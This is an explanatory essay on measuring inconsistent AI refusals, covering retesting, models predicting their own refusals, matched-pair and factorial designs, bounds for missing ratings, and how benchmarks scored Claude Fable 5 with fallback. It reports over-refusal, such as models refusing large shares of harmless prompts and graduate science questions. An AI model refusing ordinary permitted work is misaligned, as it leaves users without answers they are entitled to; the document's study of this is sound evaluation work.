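Jordan retested prompts that models had refused. Depending on the model, 1.9% to 15% of them were sometimes refused and sometimes not. He called these prompts movable, and most of them asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. For 265 pairs of a model and a movable prompt, he rewrote the prompt to ask for an explanation of the same topic and sent the model the new version four times.

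He used each original prompt's record of refusals to estimate how many of the 265 would have been answered all four times by chance if rewriting made no difference. His estimate was about 29, and almost certainly no more than 39. The models answered all four times in 263 cases, far more than regression to the mean could explain.

### Asking the model what it would refuse

If a model could predict which texts it will refuse, less repeated testing would be needed. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) tested this ability in Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.1 405B. The test used 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, from safe educational questions to clearly harmful demands, each in three wordings. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse a request and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Gondil then sent it the same request in a new conversation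 and checked the prediction.

He measured how well the models could tell the two outcomes apart with a statistic called *d′* (d-prime):

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of actual refusals the model predicted, and the false alarm rate is the share of actual answers it wrongly predicted would be refusals. The function *z* converts a proportion to a position on the bell curve. A model that guesses at random scores 0. A score of 2.4 could mean a hit rate of 88% and a false alarm rate of 12%.

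Overall, *d′* ranged from 2.40 for GPT-5.2 to 3.51 for Sonnet 4. A high *d′* doesn't guarantee accurate predictions, because a model can separate refusals from non-refusals well but predict refusal too readily. Llama scored 3.29, but only 80.0% of its predictions were correct, while Sonnet 4.5 scored 3.25 and got 95.7% right.

The models' predictions were much worse for requests that they refused in some wordings and answered in others. GPT-5.2's *d′* was 0.51 for requests it usually but not always answered, compared with 1.78 for requests it consistently answered. The table shows how often each model's predictions were correct.

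| Share of wordings refused | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 93.8% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 68.7% |
| 20–40% | 75.0% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
| 60–80% | 75.0% | 78.8% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| 80–100% | 100% | 96.5% | 95.8% | 98.9% |

The results in the middle rows are even weaker than they look. With three wordings, the model normally refused a request in the second row once and answered it twice, so always predicting an answer would be right 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 and Llama did no better, and the two Claude models did only modestly better.

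High confidence isn't a reliable guide either. When the models gave their highest confidence, Sonnet 4.5 was right 98.3% of the time, but Llama only 76.3%. GPT-5.2 gave its highest confidence to 80% of its wrong predictions. Models can help sort the clear cases, but they are least useful for the unclear ones, which evaluators most need to test.

### Are boundary texts rare?

Gondil also found that at most one request per model fell in the "true" borderline zone of 40–60% refusal. He concluded that models nearly always comply or nearly always refuse, with sharp transitions between the two.

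With one response to each of three wordings, a question's refusal rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so this design could hardly have found rates between 40% and 60%. The single exception, a question about explosives with a rate of 50%, must have had a different number of usable responses.

Suppose instead that a model refuses every wording of a request half the time. Three attempts would all agree 25% of the time, and Gondil would then have classed the request as consistently answered or consistently refused. The other 75% of the time, the request would have landed in one of the two middle rows. GPT-5.2 had 75 requests in those rows. You would expect that many from 100 requests with a true refusal rate of 50%, and about that many from 278 requests with a true rate of 10%. The data fit both, along with many mixtures of the two.

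If GPT-5.2 refused one of the three wordings and answered the other two, it might always refuse that wording, or it might refuse each wording a third of the time. Only repeated attempts at each wording would distinguish these cases. Gondil also counted partial refusals as refusals. Counting only full refusals changed the measured accuracy of the Claude and GPT models by 15 to 32 points.

Boundary texts may still be rare in some systems. Weidener and colleagues give better evidence for this because they repeated identical prompts. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had almost the same refusal rates on their benchmark, and when the researchers matched the two models' attempts prompt by prompt, the outcomes differed in only 6 of 703 cases (0.9%). If both models refuse each prompt at the same rate, the disagreement formula 2*p*(1 − *p*) applies to them too. The 6 differences could then come from just two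 or three of the 141 prompts being refused half the time, if the models treated all the others consistently. The prompts are specialised questions about protein design, probably subject to a filter, so the result may not carry over to news articles or court rulings.

### Changing one thing at a time

If a system refuses a text only some of the time, the simplest way to test whether a feature affects the refusal rate is with a matched pair. You make two versions of the text that differ only in that feature and send each many times. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, you need roughly 90 attempts per version if the true refusal rates are 50% and 30%, and about 385 if they are 50% and 40%.

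Tracing refusals to a feature requires changing only that feature, which is hard to do. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) adds a single word to an otherwise unchanged request, so any change in refusals must come from the addition. This makes the test less natural, because a word added after a request may affect a model differently from the same word inside a news report. Replacing a word within its sentence is more realistic but can change the sentence's meaning.

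Searching for similar texts after the fact gives much weaker matches. *RAW* (2026), which studies how users react to refusals, looked for matched pairs in logs of real conversations. In one pair, the open model Vicuna 13B refused a prompt in one conversation and answered the same prompt in another. But pairs matched only on a score for how risky the prompt looked could have completely different subjects, so a difference in refusals between them could come from almost anything.

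If you don't know which feature to test, you can delete passages one at a time and see which deletion lowers the refusal rate. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested this approach on single words in Llama 3.1 8B and compared it with two other methods. SHAP estimates a word's average effect across many combinations of the other words, and integrated gradients uses the model's internal calculations. People had marked the words they considered sensitive, and SHAP identified these words with an accuracy of 0.82, integrated gradients with 0.76, and deletion with 0.71. The scores therefore measure how well each method matches human expectations, which may differ from what caused the model to refuse.

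Deleting one passage at a time can fail to identify the cause of a refusal, even when the measurements are perfect. Suppose an article has log-odds of refusal of −3 without its two violent passages, and each passage adds 6. With both passages, the log-odds are 9 and the system refuses essentially every time. Removing either one lowers them to 3, a refusal rate of 95%, so neither passage seems to matter much. Removing both lowers the rate to 5%. Catching such cases requires deleting passages in combination.

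Deleting a passage also shortens the text and may leave a gap in the story, which could itself cause a refusal for missing information. Deleting a neutral passage of the same length is a useful comparison. If you test 20 passages that have no effect, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one will seem to matter. The passage with the largest apparent effect was selected for its result, as the 60 flagged texts were, so it needs a fresh test.

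### Crossing two factors

A feature may matter more for one task than for another. A crossed, or factorial, design can show this because it tests every feature with every task. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* used this kind of design to combine five introductory cues, six languages and four models. Its judge was given only the prompt and the response, without the cue, language or model name, so it couldn't favour one condition.

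In a smaller hypothetical test, an evaluator writes two versions of an article, one in plain language and one with several sensitive words, and asks a system to summarise and rate each version 50 times.

| Task | Plain version refused | Version with sensitive words refused | Rise in refusal rate | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise | 1 of 50 (2%) | 6 of 50 (12%) | 10 points | 1.9 |
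| Rate | 4 of 50 (8%) | 24 of 50 (48%) | 40 points | 2.4 |

In percentage points, the words have four times as large an effect on rating as on summarising, so the system may be especially sensitive to them when it has to judge a text.

The log-odds suggest a simpler explanation. The system refuses rating requests more often to begin with, so they start closer to the boundary, where the same push changes the refusal rate more. An interaction would mean that the push itself depends on the task. The estimated pushes are 1.9 and 2.4, a difference of about 0.46. Its standard error comes from the eight counts of refusals and answers:

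$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{1}+\tfrac{1}{49}+\tfrac{1}{6}+\tfrac{1}{44}+\tfrac{1}{4}+\tfrac{1}{46}+\tfrac{1}{24}+\tfrac{1}{26}} \approx 1.25$$

The 95% confidence interval for the difference therefore runs from about −2.0 to 2.9, though the formula is rough with counts this small. The push could be much stronger for rating, much stronger for summarising, or the same for both. Most of the uncertainty comes from the single refusal in the first cell. If the true difference were 0.46, reducing the margin of error to that size would take around 1,400 attempts per cell.

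The difference in percentage points is much clearer, at 30 points with a margin of about 19. It is the better figure for estimating how many ratings will go missing, but it doesn't show that the system reacts to the words differently in the two tasks.

### What an outsider can't identify

With enough attempts, an outsider can show that an edit changes how often a given system refuses an article. It's much harder to show why, because different causes can produce the same results. If an edit lowers the refusal rate from 50% to 27%, the model may have judged the edited article less harmful, or reacted less to its vocabulary. Or it may have written milder summaries, so that fewer of them crossed an output classifier's threshold.

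Someone inside the company could check the classifier's score for each attempt or repeat the test with the classifier turned off. Outsiders see at most whether a classifier stopped the request, and some systems don't show even that. Weidener and colleagues therefore attribute the high refusal rates they found for Anthropic's models to the whole route through which they reached the models, including any filters, rather than to the models alone.

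Without the score and the threshold, an outsider also can't tell how close a text is to being refused. If a classifier blocks any input that scores above 0.50, an article that scores 0.49 and one that scores 0.01 will both get through every time. A small edit or a slightly lower threshold could get the first one blocked but not the second. Even for refusals that the model writes itself, 100 answers in a row without a refusal can't distinguish refusal log-odds of −6 from −20.

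The lack of a version history makes it hard to compare results over time. In Weidener and colleagues' tests, Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of the harmless prompts and Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%. The models have different names, so readers can tell that the change didn't come from the prompts. But a company can also adjust a threshold without renaming the model. If an outsider then finds that an article is refused more often than last month, the article may have become more sensitive because of recent events in the training data, the classifier may have become stricter, or both.

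No published study appears to have traced intermittent refusals to specific features of a text in a model deployed in 2026. Jordan came closest, testing production models in August 2026. But his rewriting changed what the prompt asked for, so his result is about the task. The rewriting also changed the wording, and he notes that nobody has yet separated the two changes by testing a paraphrase that asks for the same thing. His prompts were short requests with no attached article whose passages he could have varied.

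## Judging a source when some answers are missing

An evaluator may never find out why a system refuses to rate some of a source's passages, but still has to decide what to conclude from the ratings it does give.

Suppose someone wants to know how accurate a news outlet is. They give a model 100 passages from the outlet and ask whether each one is accurate. The model rates 60 and refuses 40. It judges 48 of the 60 accurate, which is 80%. That is a fair estimate of the outlet's accuracy only if the model would have judged about the same share of the other 40 accurate.

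### Missing at random and not at random

For each passage, let *Y* be 1 if the model would rate it accurate and 0 if not. *Y* is defined even when the model gives no rating. Let *R* be 1 if the system refuses, and let *X* stand for what the evaluator can see about every passage, such as its subject.

If every passage has the same chance of refusal, statisticians call the ratings missing completely at random, and 80% is a fair estimate. This is unlikely here, because refusals vary so much with subject and wording. A weaker condition, called missing at random, is

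$$P(R=1 \mid X, Y) = P(R=1 \mid X)$$

The name is confusing, because the system may refuse some subjects far more often than others. The condition only requires that, among passages on the same subject, refusal has nothing to do with the rating. The evaluator can then correct the estimate. Suppose the 100 passages break down like this:

| Subject | Passages | Rated | Judged accurate | Share of rated passages |
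|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 40 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Everything else | 60 | 50 | 43 | 86% |

Crime makes up 40% of the passages but only 17% of the ratings. Giving each subject its proper weight yields 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 86%, or about 72% instead of 80%. (Ten crime ratings are too few for a precise figure.)

Ratings are missing not at random if refusal still depends on *Y* after taking *X* into account. For example, the system might refuse the crime stories with the most lurid details, which might also be the least accurate. In that case, the 50% for crime is too high, and so is the corrected 72%. A reader can't detect this from the 60 ratings, because the passages that would show it have no rating.

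Ratings of tone are especially likely to have this problem, because hostile language can affect both the rating and the chance of refusal. When Im and colleagues asked models to remove abuse from posts, the refused posts were more toxic than average. If the same happens when a model rates tone, an outlet will look milder than it is.

### Bounds that need no assumptions

Without any assumption about the 40 refused passages, the model might judge none of them accurate or all of them. The share for the whole set therefore lies between 48% and 88%. If the system refuses a share *ρ* of the passages and judges a share *a* of the rest accurate, the overall share *A* satisfies

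$$(1-\rho)\,a \;\le\; A \;\le\; (1-\rho)\,a + \rho$$

This range is as wide as the share of passages the model refuses, so testing 10,000 passages instead of 100 wouldn't narrow it if the model still refused 40%. If the passages are a sample from a larger archive, sampling error adds to the uncertainty. The range also covers only how the model would judge the passages, and the model may be wrong about which are accurate.

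The same reasoning works for scores. If 60 passages average 2 on a hostility scale from 1 to 5, the average for all 100 lies between 1.6 and 3.2.

Bounds matter most when comparing sources. Suppose the model rates 95 of 100 passages from a second outlet and judges 70 of them accurate. The second outlet scores 74%, with bounds of 70% and 75%, so it seems worse than the first outlet, which scores 80%. But the first outlet would drop below 74% if the model judged 25 or fewer of that outlet's 40 refused passages accurate. Someone who reads those passages can judge whether that is plausible.

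### Four ways to handle a refusal

Most evaluators want a single number, so they choose a way to handle refusals. The table applies four common methods to the same outlet, with invented results for the retries and the substitute model.

| Choice | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the refusals | 48 of 60 (80%) | How accurate are the passages the system rated on the first attempt? |
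| Count refusals as failures | 48 of 100 (48%) | How many passages did the system both rate and judge accurate? |
| Retry, which yields 30 more ratings, 15 of them "accurate" | 63 of 90 (70%) | How accurate are the passages the system will rate eventually? |
| Have another model rate the 40, and it judges 20 accurate | 68 of 100 (68%) | How accurate is the source by a mixture of two models' standards? |

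Counting refusals as failures makes sense for someone deciding whether to buy the system, since a refused request is no use to them, but it is a poor way to judge the outlet, which loses points for the system's behaviour. If the system refuses to process a careful report on a war crime, that report could get the same zero as a fabricated one.

Retrying brings boundary texts back into the sample, though not the ten passages that the system kept refusing. It can also distort the rating of a single passage. For example, an evaluator might ask how hostile an article is and request a quotation as evidence. Suppose the model rates the article hostile and quotes a slur in half of its responses, and rates it mild in the other half. If an output classifier blocks 80% of the hostile ratings and none of the mild ones, 100 attempts will yield 10 hostile ratings and 50 mild ones. An evaluator who retries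 until an answer gets through will therefore record "hostile" about 17% of the time instead of 50%.

When a substitute model rates some of the passages, part of any difference between those passages and the rest may come from the models. The evaluator can check this by having the substitute rate the other 60 passages too. If it judges only 42 of them accurate, compared with the first model's 48, the substitute is stricter, and its 20 out of 40 is probably lower than the first model's count would have been.

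### How evaluators scored Claude Fable 5

Companies that benchmark AI models faced the same choices in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked many scientific and security questions. They were judging the model, with test questions taking the place of the passages. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, compares what four organisations did.

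Anthropic's own apps fell back to Opus 4.8 automatically, but evaluators had to turn on fallback in the API, which most of them used. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event instead of in the answer, so testers using it had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

Artificial Analysis (2026) ranks models by its Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests. It tested Fable 5 before launch with fallback to Opus 4.8 turned on. Fable 5 came first with 64.9, about 5 points ahead of GPT-5.5, the best model from another company. Fallback occurred on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, but on only 2% of tasks in GDPval-AA, a test of real-world office work.

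On Humanity's Last Exam, the test of expert knowledge, Fable 5 scored 53%, but this is a blended score because 9% of the questions went to Opus 4.8. Fable 5's own correct answers could make up anywhere from 44% of the test, if Opus 4.8 got all of those questions right, to 53%, if it got none right. If refusals counted as failures, the low end would put Fable 5 behind the older Opus 4.8, which scored about 46% alone. This is unlikely, because Fable 5's own share was about 49% if Opus 4.8 did about as well on the blocked questions as on the rest.

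Vals AI, which tests models on professional and academic tasks, also used Opus 4.8 as the fallback because of what it called a high rate of refusals, especially on biology and cybersecurity. According to The Batch, the refusal rate on those questions was nearly 100%. Vals AI published a second set of scores that counted each refusal as a failure. Fable 5's score on the overall index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and it dropped from second place to 94th.

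If both GPQA scores come from the same run, they tell us more than either does alone. The only difference between them is the questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then got right:

$$93.18\% - 55.56\% = 37.62\%$$

Fable 5 refused at least 37.6% of the questions, and Opus 4.8 supplied about 40% of the correct answers behind the higher score. Fable 5 answered 55.56% of the questions correctly itself, so it can't have refused more than 44.4%. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer was therefore between 89% and 100%. The 55.56% score is a very poor measure of how much science the model knows, but it's a good guide to how often a chemist would get a correct answer from it with fallback turned off.

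*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) tests AI agents on long tasks from many occupations. Version 1.1 has 122 reference tasks from 55 sub-industries, according to Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark. Its evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, often switching to Opus 4.8 partway through. They separated the tasks Fable 5 completed alone from those where Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work.

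| Tasks | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed by Fable 5 alone | 22.8% | 23.8% | 15.8% |
| Diverted to Opus 4.8 | 17.6% | not given | not given |
| All | 22.0% | 24.0% | not given |

The 17.6% could mean that Opus 4.8 did worse than Fable 5 would have done, or that the diverted tasks were harder. Assuming GPT-5.5's two scores cover the same two groups of tasks, it scored almost the same on all tasks as on those Fable 5 completed alone, so it must have done about equally well on the diverted ones. This suggests that they weren't much harder, and that switching models lowered the score.

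The published figures are not quite consistent, though. If 35% of tasks were diverted, the combined pass rate should be 21.0%, but the published rate is 22.0%, which implies that only about 15% were diverted. The 35% may include tasks that the evaluators counted differently in the pass rates.

ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, at first declined to run its verified evaluation on Fable 5. It requires companies to agree not to retain its private test questions, but Anthropic keeps Fable 5 prompts and responses for at least 30 days. ARC Prize's *Results* now lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, so the foundation must have found a way to test it later. The missing score in June was unrelated to how well Fable 5 could solve the puzzles. A gap like this is far less likely to bias a comparison than one caused by the content of the questions,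 though readers still had no result.

Subject alone didn't determine where the gaps appeared. The Batch's chart of fallback rates lists ProgramBench, a programming test, at 100%, so any score for "Fable 5" on that test would belong to Opus 4.8. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a computer's command line, 20.9% of trials fell back partway through, according to Digital Applied's (2026) account of Anthropic's system card. Yet the security company Endor Labs ran Fable 5 on 200 tasks that involved fixing software vulnerabilities and found no safety refusals.

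### What later evaluations changed

Three months later, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gave both kinds of score for the new model and the number of tasks that used fallback. Readers can use these figures to calculate the score under any of the rules. The number of tasks solved and the last column below were calculated this way.

| Test | With fallback | Fallback tasks counted as failures | Fallback tasks dropped |
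|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.0% (227 of 267) | 79.0% (211 of 267) | 86.5% (211 of 244) |
| SRE Bench | 22.9% (60 of 262) | 10.7% (28 of 262) | 41.8% (28 of 67) |

On Terminal-Bench, the three rules give similar scores because only 23 tasks used fallback. On SRE Bench, 195 of 262 tasks used it, and the highest score is almost four times the lowest. Fable 5.1's 41.8% on the 67 tasks it handled alone doesn't measure its ability on the whole test, because those tasks may have been easier. If it had attempted all 262, it could have scored between 10.7% and 85.1%.

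Artificial Analysis also left fallback on for Fable 5.1, and reported that the substitutes produced about 4% of the output tokens. This can't be compared with the 8% it reported for Fable 5, which was a share of tasks. If the substitutes mainly handled short science questions, they could have produced 4% of the tokens while handling a much larger share of the tasks.

The system called "Fable 5" also changed over time. Anthropic suspended access to the model soon after the launch and later redeployed it. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that the original version solved 65.5% of tasks on the first attempt in Mercor's software engineering test. When Mercor tested the redeployed version, it scored 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss came from tasks that involve finding faults in running software, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. On Mercor's test of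 office work, the model solved 243 of 480 tasks, compared with 246 before. Mercor attributes the drop to the added safeguards. Anyone who compared the original June score with another model's score from after the redeployment would be comparing safeguards as well as models.

### When errors depend on what you are studying

Researchers increasingly use language models to label large collections of text, then analyse the labels as data. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) found that choices such as the model and the wording of the prompt could shift labelling results by 12 to 85 percentage points. Drawing on work by Ludwig and colleagues from 2025, they also explain that conclusions can be unreliable even if 95% of the labels are right, because the errors can create or hide an effect when they are related to what the researcher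 is studying.

To see how, take 1,000 articles from each of two newspapers, with 100 hostile articles in each. A model labels 95% of the 2,000 articles correctly, but all 100 of its errors are harmless articles from the first newspaper that it calls hostile. The first newspaper now appears to be 20% hostile and the second 10%, although they are the same. In a simple regression of the labels on a variable *W*, the bias in the slope is

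$$\text{bias} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(W, \Delta)}{\operatorname{Var}(W)}$$

where Δ is the labelling error. Here *W* is 1 for the first newspaper and 0 for the second, and the bias is 10 percentage points. If the model had spread its errors evenly over the two newspapers, the comparison would have come out right.

Camuffo and colleagues are concerned with wrong labels, but dropping refusals can bias a comparison in a similar way. Suppose 30 of 100 articles from one outlet are hostile and 10 of 100 from another, and a model refuses half of the hostile articles and none of the others. It refuses only 20 of the 200 articles, but among the rest, the hostile share falls to 15 of 85 (18%) for the first outlet and 5 of 95 (5%) for the second. The gap between the outlets shrinks from 20 points to about 12. A reader told only that 90% of the articles received a rating could not tell that the gap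 had shrunk.

Answers can also be incomplete without any visible refusal. Grieser, Cookson and colleagues study how models omit and add material when they summarize company risk disclosures and earnings calls. LeCompte's *Distortion/Bias in LLM Summaries of Text* describes the July 2026 revision of their paper. If a model leaves the central allegation out of a summary, and someone uses that summary to rate the outlet, the score is based on a version of the text that the outlet didn't publish.

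Camuffo and colleagues recommend varying the prompts, the models and the number of repeats, and reporting how much the labels change. This shows how stable the labels are, but it can't provide ratings for passages that every model refuses. They also advise against using models where experts disagree on the right label, which could rule out many ratings of political bias.

The best remedy for refused passages is to have people rate some of them. Suppose a person rates 20 of the outlet's 40 refused passages, chosen at random, and judges 10 of them accurate. If the same share holds for the other 20, then 20 of the refused passages are accurate. Adding the 48 that the model rated accurate gives 68 out of 100, with a margin of error of about 6 points, which is much narrower than the range from 48% to 88%. The person should also rate some of the passages the model rated, to check whether the person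 and the model apply the same standard.

### What to record

An evaluator who publishes only a percentage leaves readers unable to reconstruct any of this. A usable record includes:

- the exact text of every passage, how the evaluator chose it, and the full request, including any system prompt and answer format
- the model and version, the date, the settings, and whether fallback was on
- the number of attempts at each passage, the outcome of each attempt, and the rule for when to stop retrying
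- the type of each refusal, including whether a classifier or the model itself declined, and any category the system gave
- the model that produced each answer
- the number of passages rated, refused and given each rating, with bounds for the whole set

As *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* argues, evaluators should count safety refusals separately from refusals for lack of reliable evidence, because a single label would hide why the model refused.

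According to the documentation for Inspect, the evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), if a model declines and a substitute then answers, Anthropic's API doesn't report why the first model declined. It is therefore better to turn this fallback off, save the refusal, and send the passage to the second model as a separate request. AISI also notes that Inspect treats a refusal as ordinary output by default and passes it on for scoring. Unless the evaluator changes this, a refusal will often be scored as wrong.

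For longer tasks, it also helps to record when the model refused. LatchBio tested Fable 5.1 on biology benchmarks and found that, on several of them, most refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. Typically it had already run four commands, and in 40% of these cases it had opened a file of biological data. The request alone may therefore not predict which tasks the model will refuse, because what it finds in the data can also affect whether it refuses.

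With fallback off and one attempt per passage, an evaluator would report that the system rated 60 of the outlet's 100 passages and judged 48 accurate. The system refused the other 40, of which a classifier stopped 31 and the model declined 9 (this split is invented). The evaluator would also report that the system would judge between 48% and 88% of all the passages accurate if it rated every one. Readers who think the refused passages were mostly sound, or mostly not, can then work out what that would mean for the score.
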